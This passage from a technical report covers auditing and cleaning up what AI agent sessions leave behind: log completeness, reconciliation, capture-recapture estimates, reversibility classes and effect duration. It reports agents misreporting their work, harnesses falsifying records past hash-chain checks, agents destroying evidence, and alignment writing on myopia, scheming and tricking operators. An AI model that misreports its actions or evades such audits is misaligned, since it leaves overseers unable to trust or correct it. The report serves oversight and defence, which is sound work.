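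The coverage corollary applies the lemma to claims that every action met some requirement. Suppose the agent could always have taken one more action that broke the requirement without changing any independent record the rule uses. Then a sound rule can never return "supported" for the claim. If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong answer. If the claim is true, it would be false in a second history where the agent took the extra action and the audited party left it out of its log. The records are the same in both histories, so by the lemma a sound rule can't return "supported" in either.

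Signatures can't distinguish the two histories, because they cover only the entries the audited party submitted, which are the same in both. A hash chain has the same weakness, even if an outside party keeps a copy of its latest hash. The cloud provider's record can distinguish them, because it contains the extra key in history B.

Zhao's assumption that an audited party will not record actions that never happened is doubtful, because agents sometimes report work they did not do. But dropping the assumption would not make the log better proof of completeness, since it would only increase the number of histories that fit the same entries.

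Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting one. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments in March 2026. Each of these needed a grant, which is a permission that somebody had approved beforehand on the firm's authorization server. On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, the agent's log showed that the agent sent it, and the server's log contained no grant for it. That one email contradicts the claim for all of March, provided the server's log of grants is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, the firm would have to show that the gateway captured every such email in March and that each one had a grant.

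Similarly, one unlisted server proves that an inventory is incomplete, but any number of correctly listed servers can't prove that it is complete.

Inventories have an advantage over logs of actions, because the company can sometimes list everything in a limited place, such as a folder or a cloud account. If that listing is complete and the agent can't tamper with it, any extra artifact the agent leaves there will change this independent record, so the corollary doesn't apply.

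### The case of the fourth email

In another part of Zhao's example, the records show a gap but not its cause. The agent's log contains three external emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain are valid, but the mail gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account.

If the agent sent the fourth email, its log is incomplete. The logger may not have covered the route the agent used, or it may have dropped the entry. But a person may have sent the email from the same account, in which case it would not belong in the agent's log. The authorization server has no grant for the email, which breaks the firm's policy only if the agent sent it. Zhao's verdict on the email is therefore "undecidable".

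Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message. A separate login for each session would serve the same purpose, as long as nobody else could use it. Zhao invented the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

### What Hearsay found

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem on real agents in *Hearsay*. They first examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, a requirement that excluded Claude Code. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other 13 lacked even that. A language model read the code and judged each framework, and a model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts.

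The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider falsify its own record while it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. All 28 records still passed the hash chain's check.

Records also lost content without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. SWE-agent had rejected 35 of these, so they would have left no artifacts, but nothing in the records showed that calls were missing.

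Careful reading did not make up for the lack of a second record. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, altered or added one message in each copy. Three models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies separately.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
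| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. Omissions were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected seven of the 14 with a missing reply, but also five of 13 genuine ones. Newer models may catch more of the clumsy changes, but even a perfect reader couldn't detect an omission that left exactly the record a genuine run would have produced.

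Dai and colleagues got much better results from a second record, which they called a ledger and kept outside the harness. A proxy copied every message between the harness and the model, and a monitor recorded the processes that started and the files that changed. A program then compared the messages in the ledger with those in the harness's record. A message found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and one found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

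For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The program found 64 of 66 changes: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 altered messages and all 19 inventions. Its check for inventions and alterations raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those records, which came from SWE-agent and were missing tool calls.

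A program with very loose rules might also raise no false alarms. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared unaltered records with the ledger from a different run, and the program flagged all 199 of them.

In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 changes, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals when the researchers allowed only the exceptions they had named beforehand. Adding exceptions after reading the records cut this to one. Most of the 37 were flagged because a harness saves the output of a run's last tool call but never sends it to the model, which is harmless.

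That last output is also a blind spot, because it doesn't pass through the proxy. In the strictest test, the program missed two changes, one of which replaced "FAILED" with "PASSED" in that output. The monitor had kept only the exit code, a number that indicates whether a process succeeded. In a separate test, a modified harness reported to both the model and the record that failed tests had passed. The proxy copied the false result, but the exit codes exposed it in all 11 runs where it occurred.

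The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. Over two rounds, 35 of its 100 attempts succeeded, all by repeating something genuine. After the first round, the researchers wrote a stricter rule that limited such repeats. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

The ledger is only as trustworthy as the operator who keeps it. If the model provider also stores copies of the calls, those copies can be used to check the operator's ledger. In the strictest test, OpenAI's stored copies matched the ledger on all 708 model calls. The harness must also be unable to reach the model except through the proxy, and the researchers enforced this in the same test. All the tasks were short, with no run longer than seven minutes.

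The 66 changes were to messages in a record, so 64 of 66 doesn't measure the share of artifacts that an inventory with a similar setup would find. The monitor covered processes and files in the sandbox, but it would have missed a disk that a cloud provider attached to a server.

### Fixing the expected total in advance

Operators can also expose gaps by deciding beforehand which records should exist. Zhu and Chang (2026) did this in *ClaimReceipt* for simulated sales between buyers and AI sellers. They signed a list of 30 planned transactions before running any of them, and each transaction then had to produce a final receipt. The check for missing records passed when all 30 receipts were present, but the verdict changed to "inconclusive" when the researchers withheld one.

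Dana's company could number its sessions in sequence and require an inventory from each. If it had inventories for S-0411 and S-0413 but not for S-0412, it would know one was missing. But it couldn't tell this way whether an inventory had left out an artifact, because nobody knows in advance how many artifacts a session will leave. It would also miss a session that somebody ran without a number. Zhu and Chang acknowledge the same limit for transactions that never reach the recorder.

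Without a fixed total, a set of valid records may still be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) makes this point about signed receipts for agents' actions: "The receipts that are missing are missing." An owner may have searched the wrong log, or the log's operator may have omitted an entry from the results. The project's developers therefore describe their search tool for Rekor, the public signature log, as a way to discover receipts, not as proof that none are missing.

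### Reconciling two records

Reconciliation has to run in both directions because each finds a different kind of error. Auditors test *occurrence* by checking that recorded events happened, and *completeness* by starting from outside evidence and checking that the record includes it. In an inventory, the occurrence test finds entries for things that don't exist, and the completeness test finds things that have no entry.

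Suppose the harness in Dana's session keeps the output of shell commands, and the deployment script and the test both print what they create, but the harness shuts down before it saves the entry for the agent's last call, which posted the comment. The log then identifies 14 artifacts. The company's outside record contains eight artifacts from a before-and-after comparison of files and four from a search of the cloud account for the session tag.

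| Where the artifact appears | Artifacts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | Report script, configuration file, deployment script, test output, two commits, virtual machine, storage bucket, scheduled job, service account | 10 |
| Agent's log only | Background server, pull request, API key, email | 4 |
| Outside record only | Memory note, session database | 2 |

The company now knows of 16 artifacts. It reached this count by matching the entries in the two records, which is safest with exact identifiers such as file paths and server IDs. If the log used the virtual machine's display name and the provider's listing used `vm-7f3a`, a careless comparison would count one machine as two.

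Next, the company should explain all six mismatches. The four artifacts that appear only in the log are a process, an untagged key and two items on systems that neither method searched. The company can check whether all four exist by looking in the process list, the list of keys, the code-hosting site and the sent folder. If one is missing, the log may be wrong, or somebody may have deleted the artifact since.

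Two artifacts are missing from the log: the session database and the memory note. The session database involved no tool call. The function that saved the memory note skips the logger, so anything else it saves will also be missing. The company should look for other artifacts missing from the log, including those from earlier sessions.

Explaining some mismatches requires a record of events as well as the final state. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents in workspaces where a planted file could run in place of a software module and create a marker file. Some agents later deleted or overwrote the marker, so the workspace no longer showed that the planted file had run. In another trial, the planted file had not run, but the agent had saved its own report where the marker would have been. File-system logs distinguished these cases. They also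 showed that the planted file had run 19 times for one agent that reported it had never run.

A mismatch may point to tampering. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, treats tool calls that appear in the logs but not in the session's transcript as a possible sign that someone edited the transcript. But OpenClaw may store scheduled jobs in separate session files, which could also explain the missing calls. Investigators should collect those files before concluding that anyone edited the transcript.

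The company should also test the comparison itself. It can compare the log of one session with the outside record of another, as Dai and colleagues did. If most entries still match, the matching rules are too loose.

### Seeding known artifacts

Reconciliation can't reveal an artifact that both records missed. To find out how often that happens, the company can plant artifacts and count how many its search finds.

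The idea comes from software testing. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, credit its first use there to Harlan Mills, who proposed in 1972 that developers plant known defects in a program before testing it. If testers find the planted and the real defects equally easily, then:

```
estimated real total = real ones found × number planted / planted ones found
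```

At Dana's company, one employee could plant ten harmless artifacts during a session, and another could compile the inventory without knowing what had been planted. If the second employee found eight of the ten, along with 16 artifacts left by the agent, the estimated total number of artifacts the agent left would be 16 × 10 / 8 = 20.

However, planted items are often easier to find than real ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues also report. If all ten planted items were ordinary files in the workspace, the second employee would probably find every one, and the formula would give a total of 16. The company would then have evidence that it can find ordinary files, but not that it can find a log group or a detached process.

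A more useful test plants at least one artifact for each way that an artifact can come into existence:

- a process that detaches from its parent
- a disk that the provider creates along with a virtual machine
- a log group that appears only after a scheduled job runs
- a file that the harness saves without a tool call
- a comment on an outside site, posted from the agent's usual account

The company should report the results for each kind of item separately, because an average could hide a kind that its search always misses. In Dana's case, the company would learn beforehand, from a rehearsal, that the file comparison and tag search miss the process, the disk, the log group and the comment.

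Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the search finds all ten planted artifacts, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Finding 30 out of 30 would raise that lower limit to about 90%. Both figures assume that the planted artifacts are as hard to find as the real ones. The planted artifacts also need their own list, so that somebody removes them afterwards.

Zhao proposes a similar test for auditors but has not yet run it. The test would start with complete records and planted violations, then remove fields, entries or the whole independent record, and sign the shortened log again. It would score auditors on how often they reached the right verdict, which could be "undecidable".

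### Estimating what both records missed

Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If many fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included much of the population. Software inspectors use the same method by treating a defect that two people found independently as a recapture. This report applies it to an agent's artifacts, a use that none of the studies below tested.

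The basic formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, needs the length of each list and the number of items on both. For Dana's session:

```
estimated total = n1 × n2 / m
                = 14 × 12 / 10
                = 16.8
```

The log includes 10 of the 12 artifacts in the outside record, or 83%. If it also includes 83% of all the artifacts, its 14 entries imply a total of 16.8. The company already knows of 16, so it might conclude that it has missed at most one.

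The session left 20 artifacts, but four are on neither list: the disk, the log group, the detached child process and the comment on the other organisation's site.

The estimate is too low because the two records tend to miss the same artifacts. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) explains that the formula assumes an item's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Dana's log covers 14 of the 20 artifacts (70%), and the outside record covers 12 (60%). If the two were independent, they would share about 0.7 × 0.6 × 20 = 8.4 artifacts, and the formula would give 14 × 12 / 8.4 = 20. They share ten because both methods easily find ordinary files and tagged resources. The extra overlap makes each list look more complete than it is.

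Statisticians call this positive dependence. It often occurs in public health data and leads to estimates that are too low, according to *On the estimation of population size* (2017). The two records in Dana's case aren't fully separate, because the harness both wrote the log and added the tags the cloud search relied on.

The formula can't correct for artifacts that neither record can detect, because they don't affect any of its three numbers. If the session had left 40 untagged disks instead of one, the estimate would still be 16.8. More complex methods use three or more lists, but they also need an assumption about the items on none of them. Binette and Steorts quote other statisticians' warning that this assumption "can neither be learned from data nor tested".

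The estimate can also go wrong in other ways. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) lists the standard conditions, which include a population that doesn't change during the count and records that can be matched reliably. A log group that appears between the two searches breaks the first condition. Failing to match one artifact breaks the second and changes the estimate to 14 × 12 / 9 = 18.7, which happens to be closer to the true count. The formula also gives no answer if the lists have nothing in common, such as a list of local files and a list of cloud resources.

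Tests in software engineering suggest that two lists are too few. Briand and colleagues used several versions of the method to estimate the number of defects in documents that NASA professionals had inspected, then compared the estimates with the known totals. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or five, the versions they recommended had median errors of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute low estimates to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development.

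The company should keep looking if the estimate is well above the number of known artifacts. Even if the two are close, it shouldn't stop until it has searched the places that both records leave out.

In Dana's case, a process list and a full listing of the cloud account's resources would find the child process, the disk and the log group, and would confirm the background server. The outside record would then contain 16 artifacts, 11 of them also in the log, and the company would know of 19 in total. The formula would give 14 × 16 / 11 = 20.4, which is almost right, although the company could not know that. The main benefit is that the company could add the three newly found artifacts to its list.

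Only the comment would still be missing, unless the company checked the account that posted it. To support a claim that the list includes everything the agent sent to outside sites, the company would need to set up a gateway before the session began and route all the agent's outgoing requests through it.

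## Removing or revoking what is on the list

Suppose that a week after Dana's session, her company has found all 20 artifacts and decides to move the report back to the office computer and undo what the agent did. If it deleted the artifacts in list order, the emailed key would keep working until somebody reached number 17, and the scheduled job would try to start on a virtual machine that no longer existed. The supplier, who has uploaded a price file to the bucket every day, would find out about the clean-up only when an upload failed.

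### An order for the clean-up

A safer order has five steps, and each relies on particular details in the inventory.

| Step | In Dana's session | What the inventory must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stop what can create more | Pause the scheduled job (15), the two processes (7, 8) and the virtual machine (12) | Identifier and location; for a process, its start time too |
| Disable access | Deactivate the API key (17) and the service account (18) | The service that issued each credential, and everyone known to use it |
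| Preserve evidence | Copy the session database (6), the log group (16) and the disk (13) | Where each record is and when it expires |
| Remove dependants first | Delete the job before the machine, and the key before its service account | Dependants and means of removal |
| List again | Repeat the file comparison, the process list and the cloud listing | The scope, and the searches behind the first list |

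The company should first stop anything still running, because it can undo the clean-up. If the company deleted the log group but left the job running, the provider would create a new log group that night. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that returns an agent's environment to an earlier state. It also stops the agent's sandbox before undoing anything, so that nothing inside changes halfway through. However, if an outsider is already misusing a key, the company should cancel that key before doing anything else.

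Pausing a process is better than killing it, because its memory may hold the only record of what it was doing. The process's start time matters because Linux reuses process numbers, and an entry that lists only "process 504" could lead somebody to kill an unrelated program a week later.

Copying evidence also takes care. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on repairs to computer systems. In 13 of them, the agent at least once took a diagnostic step that could destroy evidence, such as opening a SQLite database before saving its write-ahead log. That log is a separate file of recent changes, which can be merged or discarded when the database is opened. If Dana's harness keeps its session database in SQLite, the company should copy all the database's files before anybody opens it.

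Dependants are usually removed before the thing they depend on, so that nothing is left calling a server that no longer exists. The disk is an exception. It has to be removed after the machine, because providers normally refuse to delete a disk while a machine is using it. If nobody recorded the dependants, reverse order of creation is a reasonable guess, since later things tend to build on earlier ones. Planarian undoes an agent's remote actions in that order. But the order of creation in the session doesn't reflect links that people added afterwards, such as the supplier's uploads.

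The last step is necessary because a removal command can succeed without removing everything. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of undoing five prepared failures, with three trials of each. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, largely because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking. Running Git's clean command after the reset brought the median to zero, but in three of the 15 trials the work still couldn't continue because the failed step had changed file permissions. A second listing should therefore compare permissions as well as contents.

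### What can be undone

Deleting some artifacts removes every trace of them, but others have effects that deletion can't undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five reversibility classes, each with a default rule for how freely an agent may act. The paper classifies tool calls, not artifacts, so the last column applies its definitions to the constructed session.

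| Class | Meaning | Default rule for the agent | Dana's artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | None |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be put back exactly | Act, then notify | Files (1–6), processes (7, 8), commits (9, 10) |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Pull request (11), virtual machine (12), disk (13), bucket (14), scheduled job (15), log group (16) |
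| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to credentials and access | Ask each time | API key (17), service account (18) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Email (19), comment (20) |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, whoever is undoing the change already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Most of the R1 items in Dana's session did not exist beforehand, so the company only has to delete or stop them. The configuration file did exist, and the before-and-after comparison saved only a hash of it, which shows that the file changed but can't bring back the old text. Unless a backup or the repository has a copy of that text, the file does not belong in R1.

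Deleting the virtual machine stops the charges but doesn't refund the week it has already run, and a closed pull request stays visible to colleagues. The company can probably accept both of these lasting effects, which makes the original actions compensable.

The email is harder to classify. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scale and classes a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery to an outsider in R4, even if somebody can delete the stored message. The company can cancel the key in Dana's email, but it can't make the supplier forget the rest of the message.

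One call can also have effects in several classes, and Waghmare and Sufi give the call the highest. Tool call 57 created credentials along with the virtual machine, so the whole call would be at least R3. That is sensible when deciding whether to let the agent go ahead, but for a clean-up it's more useful to class each artifact separately, because the company can delete the machine before deciding what to do about the key.

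These labels are judgements, and people disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry covers 536 tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface to outside services. Of the 203 tools that change anything, it labels 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were higher than the registry's. The registry also labels a Git commit as restorable, but in their tests the documented undo lost the record of a merge still in progress. The "means of removal" given in an inventory is likewise a guess until somebody has tried it.

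Removing an artifact is also an action, so it has a class too. The bucket now holds a week of the supplier's price files, and deleting it would be R4 if nobody has another copy.

### Deleting too much or too little

A clean-up can delete something that a person now relies on or leave something active that should be gone, and avoiding one error tends to cause the other.

Waghmare and Sufi show the trade-off in a small test with text files. An agent edited a file, somebody else then changed it, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

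| Method | Later change in another paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole old file | Agent's edit gone, later work lost | Agent's edit gone, later work lost |
| Put it back only if nobody has changed it since | Both edits stay | Both edits stay |
| Merge the old text with the later changes | Agent's edit gone, later work kept | Both edits stay |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the file. The changes came one after another, so the test doesn't cover two people saving at once. In a similar database test, dropping a table the agent had created also erased a row somebody had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check against that state would have passed.

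Dana's commits carry the same risk. If a colleague has committed since, the usual command to go back one commit removes the colleague's work from the branch and leaves the agent's in place, as Waghmare and Sufi found in their Git tests. The company should instead reverse each of the agent's commits by its identifier.

Agents also make destructive mistakes during clean-ups. Gao and colleagues' review of 16,511 recorded commands flagged three destructive deletions, including deleting a live copy of a database's data and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group. The review may have missed others, because the logs were incomplete and unflagged commands were not necessarily safe.

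Quarantine, which means switching an artifact off without deleting it, reduces both risks. If someone turns out to need it, they lose it for a few hours instead of permanently.

| Artifact | How to quarantine it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Stop it | The disk, with its data and its charges |
| Scheduled job | Pause it | Its settings, so somebody could resume it |
| API key | Deactivate it | A key that an administrator could reactivate |
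| Storage bucket | Block uploads and downloads | The files and their storage charges |
| Background server | Freeze the process | The memory it occupies |
| Memory note | Move it out of the folder that the harness reads | The text |

The quarantine should last at least one full cycle of whatever might depend on the artifact. For the nightly report, a couple of days may be enough. If somebody uses the bucket only for month-end accounts, the company would have to wait more than a month to find out. To keep the quarantine from becoming permanent storage, each entry needs a date for the final deletion and the name of the person who will decide whether to go ahead with it.

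Blocking access is a poor choice for sensitive data that should not exist at all. A picture of a customer in a blocked bucket still exists, and an employee with the right permission can unblock the bucket. The company should delete the picture and keep only the evidence it needs, such as the file's hash and location.

### How well agents and tools clean up

It would be convenient to give the agent its own list and ask it to tidy up, but the available evidence is discouraging. Gao and colleagues ran each of their 18 combinations three times on 12 tasks, and checked more than whether the repair worked:

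| What they checked | Checks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system worked again | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair would last, for example after a restart | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent had cleaned up | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

All the clean-up checks came from two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, the agent had to restore trust between servers and close the incident. Many agents got the data flowing again, but in 53 of 54 attempts they left the marker for an open incident in place. In the other, a job scheduler's settings had drifted, and the agents passed 188 of 432 checks for leftover packaging files and wrong limits.

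Two tasks are too few to show how often agents miss clean-up in general. The agents couldn't see the scoring scripts, so an agent given an explicit list might well do better. Some of what remained was part of the original fault rather than something the agent had made. Still, the results suggest that agents often stop once the service works, and every combination missed some clean-up in at least one attempt. Anyone who asks an agent to clean up should check each item afterwards.

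Little research on agents deals with undoing changes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or other state between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what it required. The total includes surveys and benchmarks, which wouldn't be expected to offer rollback, and Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates. But they searched specifically for work on rollback and deletion, so the low number is unlikely to be the result of a search that missed relevant work.

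The survey also explains why deleting an agent's memory takes more than one step. A fact that somebody asks an agent to forget may survive in raw logs, summaries, search indexes and skills the agent derived from it. If another session has read Dana's memory note, deleting the note won't remove what that session copied from it.

Coding tools offer checkpoints, which are saved versions that a user can return to, but these can miss some changes. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's checkpoints do not track changes that shell commands make to files, so rewinding can't undo them. Anthropic gives the same limit for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, where checkpoints track only changes made with the tools for writing and editing files and notebooks.

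Other tools take wider snapshots. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI saves the project's files when a user approves a tool that changes files. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a coding agent that saves a snapshot each time it changes a file or runs a command, so its snapshots can include the command's changes to the project.

In Dana's session, a rewind in Claude Code would restore the three workspace files that the agent wrote or edited directly, but not the test output, because a script wrote it. Cline's snapshots would cover the test output too. Neither would stop the background server, delete anything in the cloud or recall the email. The snapshots are also residue. Gemini CLI keeps its copies in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, so a secret deleted from the project may still be in that folder.

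### Holding effects back, or grouping them for undo

Some systems try to make removal easier by preparing for it while the agent works. The simplest is a transactional sandbox, which is meant to ensure that each command either completes or leaves no trace. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a version that runs harmless commands directly and blocks a short list of destructive ones. For any other command, the sandbox copies the workspace, runs the command, and restores the copy if the command fails.

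The sandbox restored the workspace in all 20 trials with a failing command. Installing a package in a 250 MB project took 6.51 seconds with the sandbox and 4.69 without it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but those two times imply about 39%. The larger drawback is that the sandbox discards its copy whenever a command succeeds. Every step in Dana's session succeeded, so no copy would be left to restore from a week later.

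Cordon puts the agent's file changes in a shadow copy of the workspace and holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. When the agent finishes the whole task, Cordon checks everything together, including where the contents of each message came from. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all. Dana's email would have waited in the outbox, where a check could have found the key before the supplier received it.

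In Chen and colleagues' 15 trials, discarding the changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left nothing behind. In a separate test on 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped the harmful action every time, though the researchers designed the tasks themselves. When people approved all or some of the actions, the tasks took about 22% longer, including the wait for approval. Excluding the wait, they took less time than usual because the agents made fewer calls to the model.

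Holding actions back works better for messages than for cloud resources. The deployment script needs the new server's identifier before it can set up the job, and a request still in the outbox returns no identifier. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only record what happened and help someone compensate for it.

Planarian lets actions happen and prepares to reverse them. At a *statepoint*, it freezes the sandbox and saves the files, the memory of running processes and its position in the sequence of calls to remote services. To return to a statepoint, it reverses the remote calls made since then and then restores the files and processes. Before a database change, it saves the old rows. It also notes which rows the change affected, so that it can restore the old values and delete any new rows.

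This added between 1% and 3% to the time that system and database tasks took, partly because Planarian takes many of its snapshots while the agent is waiting for the model. Saving a full copy each time added 20% on one set of tasks and 59% on another. But Guo and colleagues have built the remote part only for SQL databases. Planarian rejects any remote request that it has no way to reverse, so it would have blocked the email if the email tool had sent its requests through Planarian. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same remote data, which would not be true of a bucket that the supplier uses every day.

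| Design | Measured cost | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional sandbox | 1.82 seconds on a 4.69-second installation | Commands that succeed; anything outside the workspace |
| Cordon | About 22% more task time with approvals, on risky test tasks | Actions it has already released; tools it cannot observe |
| Planarian | 1% to 3% more task time | Services other than SQL databases, in the current version |

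Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also create new artifacts. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that repeats its work after a restore but words its requests slightly differently. An outside service may treat the repeated requests as new and make a payment twice or grant a permission that somebody had withdrawn. The rollback should therefore not erase the record of what the agent sent outside.

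A better model would not remove these limits. As Zhai and colleagues argue, how hard an action is to undo depends on the action itself, and planning afterwards cannot unsend an email. An operator can make an agent's work easier to undo by giving it tools with an undo function, or by leaving irreversible steps until the end of the task.

### Throwing the environment away

An operator can avoid much of this work by running the agent in an environment that exists only for the session. Deleting that environment removes everything inside it, including artifacts that nobody listed. If Dana's agent had worked in a disposable copy of the office computer, deleting the copy would have removed ten of the 20 artifacts. Using a separate cloud account for the session and closing it afterwards would have removed another seven. The pull request, the email and the comment would have remained.

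Dana wanted some of those 17, though. The report was supposed to run every night, so somebody would have to move the script, the job and whatever they need somewhere permanent before deleting the rest. That also requires a list, but of what to keep, and Dana can start it from what she asked for. Anything she forgets will be deleted, rather than left in place as it would be with an ordinary inventory. That is often the better mistake for Dana, because she would notice a missing service account the next morning, when the report failed, but might never notice a server left behind.

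Disposable environments work best when the result is a file or a code change that someone can inspect and copy out. They are less suitable for setting up a service, and deleting one does not remove messages or posts that an agent has already sent. For example, deleting OpenAI's training and testing systems would not have taken down any of the user images that its agents posted.

Deleting a sandbox deletes the logs kept inside it, so the operator has to copy them out first. Someone also has to check that each sandbox is really gone, because sandboxes can be left behind, as happened at Amazon.

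## Judging how long a session's effects last

Dana's session took three hours, but the scheduled job it created would have run every night, with no agent involved, until somebody stopped it.

An agent's *optimisation horizon* is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action. The duration of its effects is how long the things it made keep acting or remain usable. The two can be very different. For example, a builder who cares only about today's pay can pour a concrete floor that lasts for decades.

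### Why a short horizon doesn't limit the effects

Alignment researchers call an agent with a short horizon *myopic*. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question. Such an agent should have no reason to cooperate now in order to defect later. But myopia restricts what the agent plans for, and its actions can still have consequences it never considered. In a comment on the post, Abram Demski pointed out that an agent with a one-second horizon might consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half second.

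Hubinger also noted that a myopic agent may produce something that isn't myopic, so any guarantee about the agent must also cover what it builds. He was discussing policies that a model finds by searching, but operators have a similar problem when an agent sets up another agent or a recurring job during a session.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that gains nothing from affecting the outside world. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, and its episode ends before the door opens, so its rewards for that episode are fixed before it can affect anything outside. The episode can still have outside effects, because the operator can act on the agent's answers afterwards.

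Cohen and colleagues also identified a loophole. The agent might believe it could trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator would start a process that altered the rewards stored on the agent's computer. They therefore made the agent favour models of the world in which nothing outside the room changes during an episode. They proved that, under their assumptions, the agent would probably stop planning for outside effects eventually. However, their algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

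Training an agent on short episodes doesn't guarantee a short horizon either. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent's reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

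Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agents to value only the current round, so the agents should have defected. Those with a simple learning algorithm almost always did. But many agents learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. Another standard method, Q-learning, led to 80% to 90% cooperation in three of five runs, even without population-based training. The Q-learning agents rarely changed their choice, so they mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was.

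Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the game, so that a different learner received the later benefit. This worked well in the game, though up to 20% cooperation remained in some small groups. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

Carlsmith later drew a similar distinction in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He separates the unit that developers call an episode, such as one chat, from the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about results. Even if the two match, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins over ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting them for all time instead of just for those ten minutes, because both goals may earn the same reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) found that shortening the horizon removes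 some, but not all, incentives to influence people's preferences.

An operator therefore has to examine the artifacts, not how the agent was trained, to determine when the agent's effects will end.

### A working definition and a lower bound

This report's working definition of the duration of a session's effects is the time from the session's end to the last moment when any of the session's artifacts can act or be used.

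```
duration = latest end time of any artifact − end of session
```

"Can" is important here. An access key that nobody uses still counts for as long as it works, because somebody could use it tomorrow.

Four of Dana's 20 artifacts run by themselves: the background server, its detached child process, the virtual machine and the scheduled job. Apart from the cost of keeping some of them, such as the disk, the other 16 matter only if a person, a program or a later session reads or uses them. An operator should work out a separate duration for each group. Many files and messages have no end date, so a single duration for everything would usually be "no known end", which wouldn't help anyone decide when to stop watching for running programs.

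Suppose the company's list omits the detached process. Immediately after the session, the company deletes the scheduled job and stops the background server. It sets the virtual machine to delete itself in seven days so that employees have time to copy anything they need.

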